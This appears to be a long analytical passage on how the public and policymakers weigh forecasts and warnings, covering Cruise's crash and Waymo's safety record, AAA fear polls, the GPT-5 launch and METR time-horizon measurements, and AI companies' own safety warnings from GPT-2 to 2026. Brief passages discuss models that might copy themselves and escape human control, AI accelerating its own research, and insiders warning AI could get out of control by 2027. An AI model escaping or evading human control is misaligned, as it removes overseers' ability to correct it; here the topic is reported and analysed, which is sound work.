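Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they began meeting officials. California's DMV said Cruise showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video in several meetings, but that a bad internet connection had probably interfered. It also concluded that staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus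 them" attitude towards regulators.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports, and another $500,000 after admitting it had given federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

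California let Waymo keep operating throughout. Officials had good reason to distrust what Cruise told them, but they did not treat its dishonesty as evidence about Waymo.

### The AAA polls

AAA has published its results in press releases and fact sheets, beginning with *Three-Quarters of Americans "Afraid" to Ride in a Self-Driving Vehicle* (2016). Some details in the table come from news reports. FenderBender's *Most Consumers Still Uneasy About Self-Driving Cars* (2016) gives the sample size for the first survey, and Transport Topics' *Fear of Autonomous Vehicles Rises After High-Profile Roadway Deaths* gives the dates of the April 2018 survey. The full results for 2021, 2022 and 2025 come from AlbanyCEO's *AAA* (2021), Motor1 and InsideEVs.

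| Survey | Sample | AAA's term for the vehicle | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published March 2016 | 1,832 | self-driving | about 75% | – | about 20% |
| January 2017 | 1,012, phone | self-driving | 78% | 4% | 19% |
| December 2017 | 1,004 | fully self-driving | 63% | – | – |
| April 2018 | 1,014, phone | fully self-driving | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| January 2019 | 1,008, phone | fully self-driving | 71% | – | – |
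| *New method* | | | | | |
| January 2020 | 1,301, mostly online | drives itself | about 60% (the remainder) | 28% | 12% |
| Published March 2021 | – | drives itself | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | – | self-driving | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| January 2023 | 949, mostly online | fully self-driving | 68% | 23% | 9% |
| January 2024 | 1,010, mostly online | fully self-driving | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| January 2025 | 888, mostly online | self-driving | 61% | 26% | 13% |

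The 75% and 78% figures reported for early 2017 come from the same survey. The fact sheet, AAA (2017), rounds the result to "three-quarters", while the announcement published by WYRZ says "Three-quarters (78 percent)". The results by gender support the higher figure, since 85% of women and 69% of men were afraid, which averages 77%. The 75% for 2016 may also be rounded.

AAA's polls are not evidence of a long decline in trust in driverless cars. Between 2018 and 2025 the share of people who would trust the vehicle apparently fell from 20% to 13%, while the share who were unsure rose from 7% to 26%. But AAA replaced its telephone survey with a mostly online panel in 2020, and its *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) warns that the results are not directly comparable with earlier ones. The first survey with the new method already found 12% trusting and 28% unsure, almost the same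 as in 2025. This is probably because people filling in an online form can see "unsure" among the answers, whereas on the telephone they often have to volunteer it.

Chance also accounts for some of the movement. Each survey has a margin of error of about four points, so two surveys can differ by nearly six points when opinion has not changed. Among surveys using the same method, only the fall during 2017, the rise in early 2018 and the rise between 2022 and 2023 clearly exceed this. The fall from 68% in 2023 to 61% in 2025 only just exceeds it.

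### Fear and the missed dates

Drivers did not become more afraid when Nissan, Ford and Lyft failed to deliver, which is evidence that broken promises did not cause their fear. About three-quarters of drivers were already afraid in early 2016, before any date in the table had passed. That share fell to 63% during 2017, while companies were still making confident forecasts. Companies had promised driverless cars most heavily for 2020 and 2021, and the share of drivers who were afraid was 60% at the start of 2020, 54% in 2021 and 55% in 2022.

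Many people also still believed the forecasts. AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) reports that 55% of Americans expected most cars to be able to drive themselves by 2029. In the same survey, 71% were afraid to ride in one, so at least a quarter of respondents held both views. According to the accompanying fact sheet, AAA (2019), 53% of those who did not expect this thought people would not trust the cars and 52% thought people would not want to give up driving, but only 34% thought the technology would not be ready.

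Belief in the forecasts may have weakened since. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala), a survey of 8,567 adults in early 2026, found that just over half doubted that self-driving cars would be widely available in the near future. The two surveys asked about different things, so they cannot show a trend. AAA's annual question is about fear, and someone who had stopped believing the companies' dates could still give the same answer. The polls are evidence against the idea that missed dates made people more afraid, but they cannot show whether people trusted the next forecast less.

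### Fear after crashes

Crashes fit the timing better. Herzberg died less than three weeks before AAA's April 2018 survey, and a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died in California five days after her. The survey found that fear had risen ten points since December. AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) reports an even larger rise, from 49% to 64%, among millennials, who had been the keenest on the technology. Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018) also links the change to the Uber crash. Fear was still at 71% nine months later.

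The crashes only returned fear to roughly its 2016 level. The drop in fear before the crashes is harder to explain. Fortune (2018) reported that it was also large among millennials, from 73% to 49%. People who had recently become less afraid of the technology may have been the easiest to alarm.

The jump from 55% to 68% between 2022 and 2023 was as large, but no single event explains it. AAA Oregon/Idaho (2023) attributed it to well-known crashes in which drivers had relied too much on driver assistance. If that is right, people applied their judgement of cars that need a supervising driver to cars that do not, which would be a clear case of spillover. Valdosta Today's *Fear of self-driving cars on the rise* quotes another AAA spokeswoman who gave the same explanation and said AAA had not expected such a large change. But AAA had not asked respondents why they were afraid, so the explanation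 is an informed guess.

The survey showed that many people confused the two kinds of car. Twenty-two percent expected systems with names like "Autopilot" to drive without supervision, and nearly one in ten thought they could buy a car that would drive itself while they slept. A year later, according to AAA Oregon/Idaho's *AAA Survey finds Drivers remain Anxious about Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), about one in ten still believed this and another three in ten were unsure.

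Cruise is the best evidence that a serious crash does not always raise fear of driverless cars across the country. In the three months before AAA's January 2024 survey, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the company misled officials, and it lost its permits. Yet 66% of respondents said they were afraid of driverless cars, down from 68% a year earlier. Perhaps few people outside California followed the story, or the people it would have alarmed were already afraid.

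### What riding in one changes

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 U.S. adults in February 2026, only 5% said they had ridden in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Seventy-one percent said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in one, including 43% who chose "not at all". Among those who had taken a ride, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else.

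Batur and Pendyala found a similar gap. About 7% of their respondents had ridden in a self-driving car, and 72% of those would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of the rest. But people who were never afraid are more likely to order a driverless taxi, so the ride cannot explain the whole gap. Riders also tended to be younger, richer and better educated, and those groups are more comfortable with the cars anyway. To measure the effect of the ride, researchers would need to offer free rides to a random half of a group and survey everyone afterwards.

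Even if riding in a driverless car caused the whole difference in comfort between riders and other people, national opinion would change slowly. If the share of Americans who have ridden in one doubled from 7% to 14%, and the new riders became as comfortable as the existing ones, overall comfort would rise from about 25% to 28%. AAA's yearly survey could not reliably detect a change that small.

Living near driverless cars does not seem to be enough to make people trust them. In Los Angeles County, a major market for Waymo, only 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed in spring 2026 had recently used a driverless ride service, and most doubted its safety (MyNewsLA, *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) reports that 74% of American drivers had heard of robotaxis and 53% would not choose to ride in one. The unease extends beyond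 the United States. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

The most consistent surveys suggest that familiarity affects trust when people use the technology themselves. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports surveys in which about 2,000 drivers a year watched a video explaining the levels of automation and then answered the same questions. Trust in Level 2 driver assistance, which most newer cars now have, rose between 2019 and 2025. Trust in cars that need no driver (Levels 4 and 5) fell, as did comfort with fully automated robotaxis. Comfort with fully automated trains rose, so the drivers were not turning against automation in general.

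A group of 316 drivers answered the survey twice, first in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. The share who said they would be most comfortable owning a Level 4 or Level 5 car fell from about 34% to about 25%, and most of those who changed their minds now preferred a car that still needed a driver. The group does not represent the whole country, but a change of survey method cannot explain why the same people gave different answers.

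The foundation suggests that coverage of robotaxis driving past stopped school buses or through active police scenes may have raised doubts. Missed dates could also have contributed, since most of them passed during the decline. The survey had no questions about either, so it cannot separate their effects. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) suggests that opinion may have begun to improve more recently.

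### Waymo's safety record and the freeway ban

Comparing fear with actual danger requires a record of how safely the cars drive, and Waymo has by far the longest. Waymo's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, covered more than 270 million driverless miles up to June and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

To make such comparisons, Waymo's researchers divide the number of injury crashes the company reports to federal regulators by the miles its cars have driven. They calculate the human rate from police records and traffic estimates for the same cities. They also raise the human rate to account for crashes that people don't report to the police.

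Each of these steps can be criticized. Waymo chooses the benchmark and does the analysis itself, and a larger allowance for unreported human crashes makes its cars look better. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars without modern safety features, so a sober, attentive person in a new car would be a tougher comparison. These objections could shrink the 82% difference, but a difference that large would be hard to explain entirely this way. The record is much less informative about deaths, because at the national rate of roughly one per 80 million miles, human drivers would cause only three or four in 270 million miles, too few for a precise comparison.

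Counts of injury crashes also leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of its cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV said cars had kept entering construction zones despite Waymo's attempts to correct the problem. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had involved no collisions or injuries.

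If so, they would not have changed the 82% figure, yet a car that drives into a work zone could easily kill someone. The DMV and Waymo's analysts can both be right, because the crash rate describes the average mile and the DMV was concerned with one unusual situation. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that the ban will stay in force until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company had already had to halt freeway rides in California once that year.

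Whether the public overestimates the danger depends on what people mean by fear. In 2016 no company had a long driverless record, so caution was reasonable. Someone who now believes that a Waymo car is more likely than a human driver to injure them on a city street is probably wrong. But AAA asks about self-driving vehicles in general, and Waymo's record is weak evidence about the safety of Tesla's cars or anyone else's. Fear can also reflect more than the perceived odds of injury. In AAA's 2020 survey, 72% of Americans said they would feel safer if they could take control, while only 47% said they would feel safer knowing the car had passed rigorous tests. For many people, a large part of the problem seems to be the lack of control, which better crash statistics would not change.

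### Lives saved and the federal bills

Members of Congress relied on a different kind of forecast, the number of lives driverless cars would save. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote. The bill would have let each manufacturer sell up to 100,000 cars a year that did not meet existing federal safety standards, some of which assume a human driver. It would also have stopped states from regulating the cars' design or performance. A Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, the following month.

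Supporters pointed out that more than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and that federal researchers had traced 94% of crashes to drivers. AAA's 2017 fact sheet repeated a similar estimate, that connected and automated vehicles could prevent up to 80% of crashes. In the same document, AAA's engineering director, Greg Brannon, said it was "too soon to tell" whether autonomous vehicles were safe.

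The 94% figure is the share of crashes in which a driver's mistake was the last event in the chain leading to the crash. It does not show how many crashes a computer would avoid, because software can make mistakes too, as the Uber car did. IIHS estimated in 2020 that self-driving cars might prevent only about a third of crashes if their only advantages were seeing better than people and never being drunk or tired. To prevent most of the rest, manufacturers would have to program the cars to put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

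The Senate bill never reached a floor vote. Dianne Feinstein and several other Democratic senators argued that the technology was unproven and that Congress should not override state rules before federal ones existed. Some also wanted to protect injured passengers' right to sue. The death in Tempe strengthened their case, and a last attempt to pass the bill failed in December 2018. The senators were responding to a safety warning. Disappointment with the industry's forecasts cannot have been the main reason, because most of the promised dates had not yet arrived.

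Neither of the 2017 bills became law. Federal regulators set vehicle safety standards and can order recalls, but states still decide where driverless cars may operate. California has used that power against Cruise and Waymo, each time over specific failures by one company.

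## The launch of GPT-5 and the claim that AI had stalled

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, the new model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. It disappointed many users, and within about a month two White House advisers had publicly dismissed fears that extremely powerful AI was close. Compared with the driverless-car bills, the launch is a more direct test of whether a disappointing product leads policymakers to lower their estimate of future danger.

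### What OpenAI led people to expect

People expected a lot from GPT-5 partly because of its name. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* notes that GPT-4 was so much better than GPT-3.5 that companies such as Duolingo and Morgan Stanley built it into their products. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argues that OpenAI had led people to expect each new number to mean a bigger model, much more computing power and a large jump in ability.

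Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised expectations further. In January 2025 he wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Goldman (2025) in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*. AGI usually means AI that can match human experts at most intellectual work. At the launch, Altman said GPT-5 could "instantaneously create an entire piece of computer software" on demand. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) describes a demonstration in which an OpenAI researcher typed two paragraphs and got a seemingly working web app in under a minute.

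Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, wrote in *The New York Times* that Altman had implied GPT-5 could be tantamount to AGI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Marcus's essay at length in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025) and replies that Altman had suggested AGI might come fairly soon but never said GPT-5 would be AGI. Mowshowitz is right about what Altman literally said, but a company that says it knows how to build AGI, and then releases a model with a name it has been saving for over two years, can expect people to connect the model with that claim.

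### What went wrong with the launch

GPT-5 was a group of models. A "router" sent each question to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons at length. GPT-5 was better at coding than OpenAI's earlier models and scored 74.9% on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, it trailed Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI.

Altman said that OpenAI could have built "another giant model" but did not have enough computer chips to run it for everyone who wanted it, so it tried to make a capable model that was cheap to run. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5*, an essay on how Washington received the launch, quotes this explanation and lists many of the complaints in the table.

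| Complaint | What it concerned | What it suggests about AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 made mistakes in simple maths, counting and reworded riddles. | The model | It was still unreliable, though critics often chose questions likely to trip it up. |
| It was only slightly better than o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. | The model | Little had changed in a few months, but the gain since GPT-4 was large. |
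| The router was broken. | The rollout | Very little, since users could get a weaker answer than GPT-5 was able to give. |
| Usage limits were tight and some features were missing. | The rollout | Nothing. |
| GPT-5 seemed colder than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had withdrawn. | The loss of an older model | Nothing, since these users missed GPT-4o's personality. |

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" parts of the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

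The sceptics were right about much of this. GPT-5 was not AGI, it still made things up (though less often than earlier models), and few people saw it as a great leap. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI hype, told the *Financial Times* that its performance was mid-tier across a range of tasks and that its real strengths were cost and speed. Marcus was less fair when he wrote that it "couldn't count reliably". The mathematician Daniel Litt agreed that anyone could get frontier models to fail basic maths questions, but thought reporting this in a newspaper would probably mislead readers about what the models could do.

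### How the White House advisers and Marcus read it

David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, posted his assessment on X on Saturday 9 August, two days after the launch, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). The post, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), begins "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Sacks wrote that "doomers" had predicted the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, several companies' models were clustered at similar levels and kept overtaking one another. He called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself".

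Sacks referred only to the "latest releases" and did not name GPT-5. Those releases also included open models that OpenAI had just published. He praised "strong improvement" across the top companies and did not say that progress had stopped. He also acknowledged that the situation could change.

Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He promised to explain his reasons separately, but Mowshowitz wrote in September that the only reason he had heard was GPT-5.

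In his essay "The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking", Marcus argued that GPT-5 showed "decisively that scaling has lost steam", meaning that making models bigger no longer brought the expected gains. He also called for rethinking government policies built on inflated expectations.

Together these statements suggest an argument in four steps:

1. GPT-5 fell short of its billing.
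2. Progress in AI is therefore slowing.
3. Warnings about very capable AI were therefore wrong.
4. Policy can therefore relax.

Marcus, Krishnan and Sacks each made only part of the argument. Marcus argued that GPT-5's failure showed a slowdown in scaling. Krishnan concluded from the launch that imminent AGI had been disproved, and Sacks dismissed the warnings by pointing to competition between companies. The claim that GPT-5 fell short is largely true, but the other claims do not follow from it.

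### Whether progress was slowing

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress with what it calls a time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and treats the time they need as a measure of difficulty. A model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time professionals need. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%.

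GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This figure reflects how long tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 could work alone, and models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. Of the tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

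Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure in March 2025 and found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 50 minutes. At that pace it would have reached about 82 minutes by August. GPT-5's time horizon was 137 minutes, ahead of the long-run trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024.

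The table shows what happened after GPT-5's launch. The figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes from METR's evaluation report on that model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) provides the figures for the two Claude models, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provides the last figure.

| METR's result published | Model | 50% time horizon |
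|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | about 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new and harder tasks | up to 27 hours |

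If the time horizon had doubled every seven months after GPT-5, it would have been about ten and a half hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues instead found that it doubled about every 3.6 months, so progress sped up after the launch rather than stalling.

The individual figures are very uncertain. METR's range was 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because the models were solving nearly everything in the test. METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its existing tasks, and later added longer ones, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. The trend is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic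 error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

An official in August 2025 already had enough evidence to doubt that AI progress had slowed. That July, AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In an earlier survey, experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025, and forecasters with strong track records had given it a 2.3% chance.

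In a hypothetical example, the official starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that AI is stalling. She thinks a disappointing GPT-5 is 90% likely if AI is stalling. She thinks it is still 60% likely if AI isn't stalling, because OpenAI had built the model to be cheap and had already released many of the improvements in earlier models. By Bayes' theorem, the launch should raise her estimate to 39%. But GPT-5's time horizon was on or above the trend. If she thinks that result had a 20% chance if AI is stalling and a 70% chance if it isn't, her estimate should then fall to about 16%.

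Marcus made a narrower claim, about scaling. Transformer objected that GPT-5 was not much bigger than earlier models, so it could not show how a much bigger model would perform. Marcus replied that it was surely bigger than GPT-4. OpenAI had not disclosed its size, but Greenblatt, who did not think AI was stalling, also considered GPT-5's training run much larger than GPT-4's.

OpenAI has since published data on how well 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, predicted unseen text from the company's own code before any further training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. GPT-5 belongs to the slow period, as Marcus could point out, but that period began with GPT-3.5, so the data do not show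 progress slowing around the time of GPT-5. Bigger models, more data and better training methods can all reduce the error, so the later acceleration doesn't prove that size alone was responsible.

### What time horizons leave out

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The month GPT-5 launched, METR published research showing that AI agents often wrote working code that still needed fixes to its tests, formatting or quality before anyone could use it.

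This gap remains. In November 2026, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The projected length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times what OpenAI had found in its own work and 41 times what Google had found. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

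These are good reasons not to treat a 27-hour time horizon as the ability to do any 27-hour job, but they are weaker evidence that progress has stalled. Even on designing evaluations, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

### Whether the warnings were wrong

Sacks had a reasonable point about competition, since a close race counts against a theory that predicts one company will pull far ahead. But most people who held that theory did not expect such a lead by August 2025, so it was too early to call their warning a false alarm. The best-known version, a scenario named AI 2027, described AGI arriving in 2027, and Mowshowitz gives its median date as 2028. He compares Krishnan's reasoning to that of someone who heard in November 2019 that Covid was coming and called it a false alarm in February 2020 because nobody they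 knew had caught it.

A close race also gives little reassurance about other dangers, because several companies with similar models could all sell systems that help criminals break into computer networks.

Some people did have good reason to revise their forecasts. Greenblatt had thought that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. When they fell far short, he gave less weight to the fastest scenarios. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz put the actual share at about 40% and concluded that people should give less weight to Anthropic's projections, particularly about how quickly customers would adopt AI. That conclusion was justified, but it is not a reason to discount METR's measurements, which come from a different source and had already shown that GPT-5's time horizon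 was well short of eight hours.

METR had also tested GPT-5 for danger and concluded that small improvements to similar models were unlikely to let them automate AI research or copy themselves and escape human control. An official who wanted reassurance about the next few months could have cited this finding, which was much better evidence than users' complaints about ChatGPT.

Krishnan's claim would be defensible if "imminent" meant within a year, but even Marcus did not support it over a longer period. When asked about dates, he said he might agree that AGI was 8 to 15 years away, which would put it between 2033 and 2040. Governments often plan that far ahead.

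AI has since begun to speed up its own development, though by much less than in the scenario Sacks described. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check this estimate.

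### Whether policy changed

Transformer warned that the launch could give officials "a false sense of security". Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, said that many people in Washington who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. His account suggests that the idea that GPT-5 had failed spread quickly, but not that anyone acted on it.

The administration had set its main policies before the launch. The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Mowshowitz, who was alarmed by Washington's reaction to GPT-5, notes that the deal to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates and Sacks's emphasis on market share also predated the launch. He thinks GPT-5 gave officials a new talking point for policies they had already chosen.

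If the launch affected policy, it most likely affected the sale of AI chips to China. Around the time of the launch, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD export some chips there in return for 15% of the sales. The *Financial Times* reported that, according to analysts, Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had turned to making American chips and models dominant. But White House technology staff had reportedly not vetted the 15% arrangement, and the money is a simpler explanation for it than a change in views about AGI.

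In California, a technology trade association was urging Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose SB 53, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models. The bill became law anyway, and since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Nobody has shown that GPT-5 changed any rule or vote. The record contains only rhetoric, although if officials spent less time preparing for powerful AI, there might be no record of it. People could also draw different policy conclusions from the launch. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* argued that Congress should hold AI companies to their claims, and that a company unable to manage a product launch could hardly be trusted with AGI.

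By 2026, the White House no longer treated advanced AI as harmless, whatever the advisers had believed in August 2025. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House asked Anthropic that year not to widen access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Officials were apparently worried that malicious actors would gain those abilities.

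## AI companies' own safety warnings, from GPT-2 to 2026

In most of the earlier cases, the people who warned about a product had no stake in selling it. Parnas had resigned from the missile-defence panel, and San Francisco's fire chief did not run a driverless taxi service. But some of the gravest warnings about language models come from the companies that sell them, so the public has to judge both capability claims and safety warnings from the same sellers.

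### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI issued a warning of this kind more than three years before it released ChatGPT. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text. GPT-2 could continue an opening passage coherently for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) acknowledges that only about half of GPT-2's attempts on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, and that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

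OpenAI also said in the announcement that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing. It therefore withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and released one with 117 million. It called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could build the same thing.

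Headline writers reduced OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement to an AI "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in it. OpenAI had described a risk from a whole class of models and taken a precaution it was unsure about, but the phrase suggests a settled judgement about one program. The coverage resembles what Vinsel calls criti-hype, although he coined the word for critics who borrow a seller's inflated claims. Here OpenAI itself raised the fear and described GPT-2's abilities fairly accurately, and journalists added much of the exaggeration.

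The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision. Some critics had compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which also lets people make fakes. The article replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

In May 2019 OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters and gave selected partners access to larger ones. It argued that many other groups could already train a model of that ability, so withholding it would achieve little. MIT Technology Review reported that this "staged release" had helped the company anticipate malicious uses. OpenAI published its findings that August. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it found no malicious uses of the released versions. Its partners found that GPT-2's output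 could be as credible as *New York Times* articles and was very hard to detect. OpenAI also knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. It released the full version in November.

### Whether GPT-2 was a false alarm

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was premature for that model but roughly right about the technology. It looks like a false alarm if that means any warning that isn't followed by harm. However, OpenAI's finding about misuse covered only six months and the smaller versions, and investigators can easily miss misuse when the text is hard to detect. OpenAI had also said only that people could misuse systems like GPT-2, not that they would. Criminals and propagandists have since used much stronger language models for most of the purposes OpenAI listed.

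The critics have a better case against the precaution, because withholding the full model can't have prevented much if five other groups could build it within months.

Even a warning that comes to nothing may have been justified. Suppose a company warns about a series of models, each of which really has a 5% chance of causing serious harm. About 95 of every 100 warnings will come to nothing, although the company judged the risk correctly every time. A listener who starts out undecided between this company and one whose models are harmless should revise that 50% belief only slightly after one uneventful warning:

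0.95 / (0.95 + 1) ≈ 49%

After ten uneventful warnings, the belief that the company is judging real risks should fall to about 37%. That is a meaningful loss of credibility, but not nearly enough to justify ignoring the eleventh warning. If the company had instead put the chance of harm at 50%, a single uneventful warning would lower the belief to 33%. OpenAI gave no probability for GPT-2, so nobody can say how much credibility it should have lost.

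People were still bringing up the phrase "too dangerous to release" in 2026. On 9 June, the day Anthropic released two powerful models named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a technology forum user posted a link to an old article with the phrase in its title (AbuAssar, 2026, *GPT-2*). One commenter thought caution had been fair in 2019, when nobody knew what convincing machine-written text would do, but called the claim that Mythos was dangerous a marketing gimmick. Another asked what a company could publish that people would accept as genuine, and a third thought convincing people was almost impossible. These are a few anonymous comments, but they show people using GPT-2 as a reason to discount a different company's warning seven years later.

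The commenters did not mention that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was one of the seven people who wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement.

### The warnings of September 2026

The warnings of 2026 were much graver. On 5 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay titled "An Alien Mind". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called it the most candid statement any leading AI company had made that year about what its builders think they are building. Two days later Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

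Within hours, Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. Parekh, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Coxon thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

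In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) writes that AI companies are flawed messengers because people can reasonably accuse them of marketing, shifting blame or seeking favourable regulation. Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thought this helped to explain why most people had dismissed the risk of human extinction as fantasy. He reports 159 million views for a post by a researcher who was harder to accuse of marketing AI, having left the industry.

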